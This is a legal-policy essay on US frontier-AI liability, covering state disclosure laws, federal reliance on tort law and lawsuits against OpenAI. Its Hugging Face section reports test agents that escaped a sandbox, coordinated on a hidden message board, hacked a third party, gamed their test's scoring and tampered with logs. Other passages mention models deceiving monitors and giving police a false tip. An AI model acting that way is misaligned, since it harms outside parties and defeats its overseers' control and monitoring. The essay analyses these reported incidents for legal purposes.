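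New York's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation or $30 million for later ones. Unlike the final text of SB 1047, the bill allowed penalties even without harm or an imminent risk. Before anyone was hurt, the attorney general could have sought a fine against the lab that promised a month of safety tests but ran them for only a weekend. That would have required persuading a court that releasing a barely tested model created an unreasonable risk.

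The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) described this bar under the heading "Strict Liability". The label is misleading because the bar applied before any harm occurred and only to unreasonable risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the New York approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025). It argued that duties to have reasonable protocols and safeguards would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it.

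Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that they would pass the following year. New York governors often use such "chapter amendments" to revise a bill without vetoing it. These replaced much of the bill's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators could have clarified the original bill's vague bar on "unreasonable" risk by listing factors for courts to weigh, as SB 1047 did. Removing the bar left developers with no statutory standard of safety.

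The final text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the entire 2025 version. It drops the bar on deployment, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the power to seek injunctions, although *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) still listed that power. The attorneys general of New York and California might be able to obtain injunctions under general laws against unlawful business practices, but neither state's AI law provides for them.

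The bar may have been in force for about a week. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the original act was to take effect on March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the amendments, which postponed that date to 2027, on March 27.

The amendments to the 2025 bill added a specialised office within New York's financial regulator. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider requiring more disclosure. From 2027, large developers must file a statement with the office and pay a share of its costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office has no power under the act to reject a model as unsafe, so the requirement falls short of licensing. The final act also lacks the 2025 bill's safety standard, which leaves the office without one to apply.

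### The size of the fines

The disclosure laws are tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined even if no harm results. California could therefore fine the lab that cut its testing from a month to a weekend. But another lab that promised only a weekend of tests and ran them would face no fine, although its model would be no safer.

The fines are also tiny relative to revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million every 90 seconds. Even the $30 million maximum in New York's original bill would have been less than 0.01% of Alphabet's revenue, although it would have been 6% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

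Suppose a developer promises in its framework to take the $40 million precaution from the earlier example. Breaking the promise would save $40 million and risk a fine of $1 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the attorney general might be able to count several, but would need more than 40 for the fines to exceed the saving. A company may still keep its promise because it wants to protect its reputation or fears how a broken promise would look in a lawsuit after an accident.

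### From published promises to negligence claims

None of the three laws lets victims sue a developer for damages for breaking its framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits under their acts, while California only reserves the power to seek civil penalties for its attorney general. But SB 53 and the final RAISE Act preserve rights and remedies under other laws, including ordinary negligence. A person harmed by a frontier model could still sue for negligence and use the developer's framework as evidence.

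The framework could help a victim show that the developer foresaw the danger, considered a particular precaution practical, and then failed to take it. American courts generally let juries consider a company's breach of its own safety rules but don't treat the breach as proof of negligence, partly because a company shouldn't be worse off for aiming higher than the law requires. SB 53 may strengthen the victim's position because it makes following the framework a legal duty. California law presumes negligence if a defendant violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of harm the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. The developer would reply that SB 53 was designed to inform the public, as its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, suggests. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

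Other companies' frameworks matter too. If most developers test their models for a month, a victim can argue that a developer that tested for only a weekend fell below the industry's custom. But if the whole industry is careless, a developer could defend itself by pointing out that its rivals did no better.

The best-known answer to that defence is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932 by Learned Hand, the judge behind the formula for reasonable care. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather forecasts would have warned the crews, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied them at the time. Hand held the owner liable anyway, because receivers were cheap and plainly useful. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt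 new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Hand technically found the tugs unseaworthy, a maritime law concept, but lawyers have long cited the case as an authority on custom in negligence.

Under the reasoning in this case, AI developers cannot set their own legal standard simply by publishing similar frameworks. If every company promised only a weekend of testing, a court could still find that reasonable care required a month. And if one developer published a better method, a victim could use it to show that the others could have taken the same precaution, even though it was not yet customary.

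The comparison works less well for other precautions. The radio already existed, it cost little, and its use was obvious. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, which made causation unusually easy to prove. Many of the hardest problems in AI safety have no fix like the radio. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, a victim cannot point to a cheap safeguard that the developer failed to use. She could argue that the developer should not have released the model at all, but Shavell's work suggests that courts seldom decide negligence cases on that basis. Hand's ruling also came four years after the storm. Several generations of models could appear in that time, and the precautions in dispute might be obsolete before a court ruled.

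Using frameworks as evidence may also encourage developers to promise less, because the attorney general and future plaintiffs can use a specific promise against them more easily than a vague one. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore openly weaken an inconvenient commitment and, on one reading, may even release a model before publishing the change. Rivals' frameworks limit this somewhat, since a company that promises much less than its competitors will look bad in court. That pressure disappears if they all weaken their promises, and a victim would then need a judge or jury as willing as Hand was to overrule an industry.

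### The enforcement record

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with much of a record, because the other two take effect in January 2027. In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 came into force, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). These safeguards were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

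OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with an ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Whether a company has broken the law can thus depend heavily on how it drafted its framework. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework and no rule for interpreting an ambiguous one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

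The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It had not announced any penalty against OpenAI at that point.

California has not published a count of the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a victim cannot use a records request to find out whether a developer reported an accident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines the details and leaves out company names. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

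## The Trump administration's reliance on existing liability law

While three states were writing new duties for frontier developers, the Trump administration came to argue that existing law was enough. Since September 2026, senior officials have said that the threat of liability will keep AI companies careful. The administration has added voluntary commitments, a public warning and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but no new statute.

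The dispute began on September 12, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to slow development together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* cited a July attack in which OpenAI agents undergoing a test hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei. Trump rejected the idea and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

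### The argument for making developers pay

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the administration's case to the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, arguing that the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators of AI "liable for what they build and generate". He urged both houses of Congress not to give the labs "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). On CNBC the following week, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and refused to let the government become a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

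David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, had made a similar case on the day Amodei's essay appeared. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that they could slow down on their own if they were worried (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

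This is the standard economic argument for liability. Each company weighs precautions against the damages it expects to pay, so no official has to know which precaution is right.

But Bessent's wording describes strict liability, while the law he was relying on is mostly negligence law. A developer that took reasonable care and still caused a disaster would usually owe no damages. Product liability is often stricter, but courts may not treat an AI model as a product.

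Bessent also chose a difficult example for liability law. He asked CNBC's viewers to imagine a lab employee warning of a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" while the labs asked to escape liability. Liability deters extinction less than any other harm, because extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. In Shavell's expression for a company's costs, the chance of a lawsuit would fall to zero, and so would the expected damages, however large the harm. The people who run the labs also want to survive, but they would want that without liability.

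### What the labs had asked for

Bessent told the committee that the labs were asking for a liability exemption. In his essay, Amodei made a narrower request, that the government mediate or enable talks between the companies and, for antitrust reasons, issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that it might prevent a coordinated pause. A waiver would protect the companies from antitrust cases over their talks, but the owner of a computer wrecked by a model could still sue for negligence.

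The idea already had some support in Congress. Earlier in 2026, senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Bessent had better grounds for his complaint in OpenAI's case. The company had backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for "critical harms" such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. This bill was separate from the audit law that Illinois enacted in July. In backing it, OpenAI was seeking protection from victims' lawsuits, though from a state legislature and months before the September debate. OpenAI disagreed with Amodei on antitrust. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that no waiver currently seemed necessary and that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

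Companies can probably share much of their safety research without a waiver. Agreeing to delay their products is riskier because it limits competition directly. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was to "agree not to build it". Such an agreement might break the law. Each company could legally stop on its own, but Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins, and a company that stopped would risk losing to rivals that carried on.

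Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing, with the government able to block dangerous models. But approval displaces lawsuits only in some industries. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many claims under state law, but a year later it let a patient sue a drug company over a federally approved warning label. Whether approval would shield AI developers from lawsuits depends on how Congress writes the statute.

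### Promises, warnings and subpoenas

The administration has made many demands of AI companies since September, but only the FTC's rest on a clear legal power to compel an answer.

| Measure | Legal authority | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 29 | None: voluntary | None named |
| Warning to disclose incidents, October 9 | None named | Unspecified |
| Deadline for hiring auditors, December 31 | None: part of the voluntary accord | None named |
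| FTC demands for documents and testimony | Power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them |

Trump signed the accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Each company is supposed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment. An internal team should check these controls, an independent outsider should assess whether they work, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

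*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and contains no commitments from developers that did not sign it, though its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The commitments had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs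 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the "key areas" the controls must monitor still lacked a full definition.

The accord does take effect sooner than Illinois's audit requirement, which will not begin until January 2028, a year after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. But Illinois bars financial ties between a developer and its auditor and requires the developer to publish a redacted report. None of the accord's dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm.

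The task force issued its October warning after Anthropic revealed that models it was testing had given police a false tip. It told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and said that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences. The demand is much broader than California's law, under which a company would probably not have to report a false tip that injured nobody, but California can fine a company for missing its reporting deadline.

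At its first official meeting on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for labs to report breaches and other problems. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

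The FTC has firmer powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun over the summer. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

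The FTC enforces a ban on unfair practices that is close to a duty of care. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency has to weigh costs against benefits, as in Learned Hand's formula, and it can act before anyone is hurt. But the test concerns injury to consumers, so it fits harm to a chatbot's users better than harm to a hospital that a stranger attacks with the same model. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It usually has to obtain an order first and then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

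The ban on deceptive practices could also give the accord some legal force. The FTC has long brought cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. If a lab falsely advertised that outside auditors had checked its models, the agency could try the same argument, though it would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps to extract the promises and could help to enforce them. The FTC would find it much harder to base a case on a private commitment to the White House than on a public claim to customers.

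### Informal control over releases

Trump has not been consistent about leaving safety to the courts. In mid-September he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The article also mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models and a Pentagon attempt to label the company's models a security risk.

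If officials can stop a model when they choose, developers face something like licensing without a licensing law. Under an ordinary licensing statute, a company knows what it has to prove and can appeal a refusal. Under informal control, it has to guess what officials want, and the public cannot check whether they blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. The possibility that officials could block a model also makes the task force's "unspecified" consequences more threatening than their wording suggests.

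However, there is little evidence of a general system in which every developer needs permission to release a model. The ban and Trump's remarks show only that the administration has intervened against one company, with which it has had a long quarrel. Amodei's proposal in June is evidence against such a system, since he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory, which implies that the order had left it voluntary.

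Anthropic seems to want protection from this sort of discretion. A draft bill it circulated in Congress would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and would bar every other agency and official from suspending one. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), critics complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft, but the changes it promised concerned the preemption of state laws.

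Informal approval could also weaken the liability that Bessent defends. He insisted that the government could not take responsibility away from the labs. But if officials had examined a model and allowed its release, the developer would tell the jury. The officials' consent, like compliance with a regulation, wouldn't prove that the company took reasonable care, but it would make the victim's case harder to win.

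### The case for existing law and its limits

The best case for the administration's approach starts with Amodei's own argument that AI was developing much faster than legislatures could pass laws. Negligence law already applies, and courts and companies can respond to new dangers without waiting for a rule change. The government can still contribute what it knows. For example, the Treasury oversees Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

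Bessent's other concern was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that supervises it. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor outside the administration, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies could control a new AI-only regulator far more easily than the existing legal system, with its fifty state attorneys general and thousands of potential plaintiffs. She adds that liability made cars safer, and that lawsuits over missing warnings forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had overlooked.

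Teachout also expects pressure from investors, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, and she thinks investors will refuse to fund a product that could bring ruinous damages. The market's response to Amodei's essay gives some reason to doubt this. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Stocks slipped the following Monday, but the Associated Press linked the fall to the prospect of weaker demand for chips and data centres. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors were more worried about a slowdown than about liability.

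Many developers would also be judgment-proof against damages on that scale.

Teachout wants stronger rights for private plaintiffs and additional safety laws, so her argument supports only half of the administration's position. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same distinction in his reply to Sacks, *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause but denied that this was a reason to reject regulation. Shavell's 1983 model supports Marcus, since using both liability and regulation is often the best policy under that model.

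Legal experts have a more basic objection, that existing law may not cover what autonomous agents do. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agent acted by itself. Few precedents address how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide blame between the developer and the business that used the model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil, who had wanted strict liability in SB 1047, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that perhaps no one would be held responsible.

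Some politicians who share Bessent's enthusiasm for liability have drawn the same conclusion. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Hawley, who proposed both licensing and liability in 2023, called for legislation to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. That put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since put forward a bill, and Representative Lori Trahan has drafted one that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

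## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of existing law

The attack that Bessent blamed on OpenAI's management happened while the company was testing how well its models could hack. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's disclosure by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to confine them to a sandbox, an environment with no route to outside systems. The agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone's account of OpenAI's July 21 announcement in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

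OpenAI then let three outside investigators into the company for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title added that the agents had a method of cheating on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators thought the agents were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test.

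The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 separate actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Most of the legal difficulty arises because no employee had instructed the agents to attack anyone and nobody has reported a physical injury.

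### Whose intent counts under the hacking laws

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who did what the agents did would have little defence. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), asks whether a company could be liable under the act when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

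The act requires an intent to get in, not malice, so it doesn't matter that the agents were only trying to do well on a test. The difficulty is whose intent counts. Courts attribute an employee's intent to an employer if the employee was doing the employer's work, but they have not treated software as an employee or as a person capable of intent. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI intended to get in. In 1986 Congress raised the standard for this offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to spare people who open someone else's files by mistake. OpenAI's staff meant to run a hacking test in a sandbox, and building the sandbox badly, even very badly, is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face.

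The answer could change if somebody at the company saw agents leaving the sandbox and let them carry on. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, comes close to alleging this in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, which says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them hardly matters in a negligence case. It matters a great deal under the CFAA, because a prosecutor could argue intent if the company ignored the signs, but there was no intent at all if it missed them.

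Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove the same intent. Congress barred suits under the act over negligent software design, so Hugging Face could not use the CFAA to sue over a badly built sandbox.

California's own hacking law is somewhat broader, covering anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI under this law in San Francisco on September 29. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to make the company answer for its agents' conduct. LASST also relies on a California statute that, since January 2026, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny,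 *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

That statute removes an excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI knew what was going on. LASST argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue, since the hacking law gives the right to bring a civil claim to the owner of the affected computer or data. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

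### Negligence when nothing is broken

Negligence requires no intent, so it fits the break-in better. Suppose that Hugging Face sued OpenAI for what the attack cost it.

Breach looks like the easiest element to prove. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it must, because a hacking test reveals little if the model refuses to try. But a developer that removes the safeguards has all the more reason to secure and monitor the sandbox. The agents used their message board over a period of up to a week. An alarm that reached a human within a few hours would have stopped most of what followed, and it would have cost very little compared with training the models. According to Bonta, OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous and robust monitoring, and Hugging Face could present that to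 a jury.

Causation is also unusually simple. In most cyberattacks the victim never learns for certain who was responsible, but here OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the break-in. No criminal had misused the model, so Hugging Face wouldn't have to separate a criminal's part in the harm from OpenAI's. It would still have to show that a better sandbox or better monitoring would have prevented its losses.

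The difficult element to establish is duty. The general duty of care covers injury and property damage, but American courts are much less willing to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely economic loss, meaning money lost without either. In the leading California case, a gas well outside Los Angeles leaked in 2015, thousands of residents moved away for months, and local businesses lost customers. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that the gas company owed those businesses no duty of care against such losses, even though they were foreseeable. The judges saw no sensible way to limit who could recover once they allowed one business to do so.

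A company in Hugging Face's position mainly loses staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps some customers. It has a better claim than the shopkeepers near the gas well because the agents attacked it directly, and it could argue that altering or copying data on its servers damaged its property. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. Businesses that only use Hugging Face, and lost a week's work while it dealt with the intrusion, would be in a position much more like the shopkeepers'.

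This limit would matter more in a larger disaster. An agent that took down a payments network for two days might cost the economy billions of dollars without damaging any machines. If courts refuse to compensate most of that loss, developers have no reason to count it when they decide how much to spend on a sandbox.

### California's lawsuit

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The suit appears to be the first by a state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*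 (2026).

Bonta avoided the problems of intent and economic loss by choosing other laws. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, the state doesn't have to prove that a particular victim lost money. Much of the state's case under it concerns deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was testing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties, in an environment it knew to be inadequate.

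Like enforcement of a published safety framework, the deception argument works only against a company that made promises. Bonta's other theory, public nuisance, does not depend on promises. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models endangers any computer connected to the internet. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, California courts weigh its harm against its social usefulness, a test close to Learned Hand's. They can also order a defendant to end the nuisance before it does more damage.

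Bonta is in effect asking for the kind of injunction that SB 1047 would have allowed, but without a new statute. The bill would have given judges more guidance. A judge who orders OpenAI to monitor its agents "adequately" will have to decide what that means and then supervise compliance, with no specialist staff.

It is uncertain whether nuisance law covers this case. California courts have used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed one company, not the public. Bonta responds that there were many other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that other targets included foreign government databases of health information.

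The state wants an injunction, an order ending the nuisance, the profits from the practices it complains of, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. If each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face counted, it would be $88 million, more than twice the cost of the $40 million precaution in the earlier example. Counting misleading statements can produce even more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading brochures and instructions for pelvic mesh implants.

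The complaint's front page lists two laws, and SB 53 is not one of them, although Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework. The Unfair Competition Law carries a far lower penalty per violation than SB 53's maximum, but it has decades of case law behind it and offers a broader choice of remedies.

OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to stronger safeguards. The factual part of this reply is fair, since Meta and Google have both confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The reply is weaker as a legal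 defence, because Hand's ruling about the tugs means that an entire industry can be careless, and OpenAI can hardly call a danger unforeseeable when every lab has identified it.

The case has barely begun. Defendants in California have 30 days after being served to respond, and no court has tested any of the state's allegations.

### The chatbot suits

OpenAI was already defending a different group of lawsuits, over what ChatGPT told its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in a ten-count suit, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety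 risks* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits on October 14, which share lawyers and long identical passages. OpenAI has said that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Users and their families have also sued. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions that lost him money and damaged his reputation and health. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines pleads strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and several kinds of negligence.

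These plaintiffs have advantages that Hugging Face and its customers lack, and one problem that is worse:

| | Hugging Face break-in | Chatbot suits |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's relationship to OpenAI | Stranger | Usually a user or a user's family |
| Main kind of loss | Economic | Death, injury or mental illness, sometimes with financial loss |
| Was the model on sale? | Partly: one of the models was unreleased, and the test was internal | Yes |
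| Who holds the best evidence? | OpenAI | OpenAI, but often the user's own chat history too |
| Hardest element to prove | Duty | Causation |

Florida's complaint features the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The victim and the company whose product he used are both known. OpenAI can still dispute whether the conversations caused his death, because suicide rarely has a single cause and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for it.

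The law on whether a chatbot is a product is also moving in the plaintiffs' favour. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of another teenager, and treated its app as a product for the claims about its design. That would not help a stranger whose computer an unreleased model attacked during a test, because nobody had sold the stranger anything.

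The many lawsuits against OpenAI show that existing law can reach AI companies, but mostly for harm to individual users. They are much weaker evidence that the law can reach the mass harms that SB 1047 and its successors were about.

### Ramakrishnan's repairs to negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has proposed changes that would fill some of these gaps. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence liability, with qualifications. Legal scholars who write about AI have mostly been hostile to it and have preferred strict or product liability.

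One argument for negligence is that it is general, which matters because the same model can be a chatbot, a tool and an agent, and can do harm before anybody releases it. Product liability is hard to apply to stolen models, models a company gives away, and models it uses only internally, as the Hugging Face case illustrates. Ramakrishnan also considers vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. To apply that to an AI agent, a court would need a standard for judging the agent's own conduct, and it is far from obvious whether to compare the agent with a careful person or with another AI system.

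The other part concerns benefits to outsiders. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm from a model, but the developer collects only some of the benefit. In the earlier example, strict liability rightly stopped a project that earned its developer $90 million, because nobody else benefited. Suppose the model also helps medical researchers do work worth $80 million that they don't pay for. Society is then better off with the model, because the total benefit is $170 million and the costs are $140 million (the precaution and the remaining expected harm). Under strict liability the developer would still drop the project, because it would lose $50 million, but under negligence it would go ahead. Which rule is better depends on whether the unpaid benefits of frontier models exceed the harm that remains after reasonable care, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

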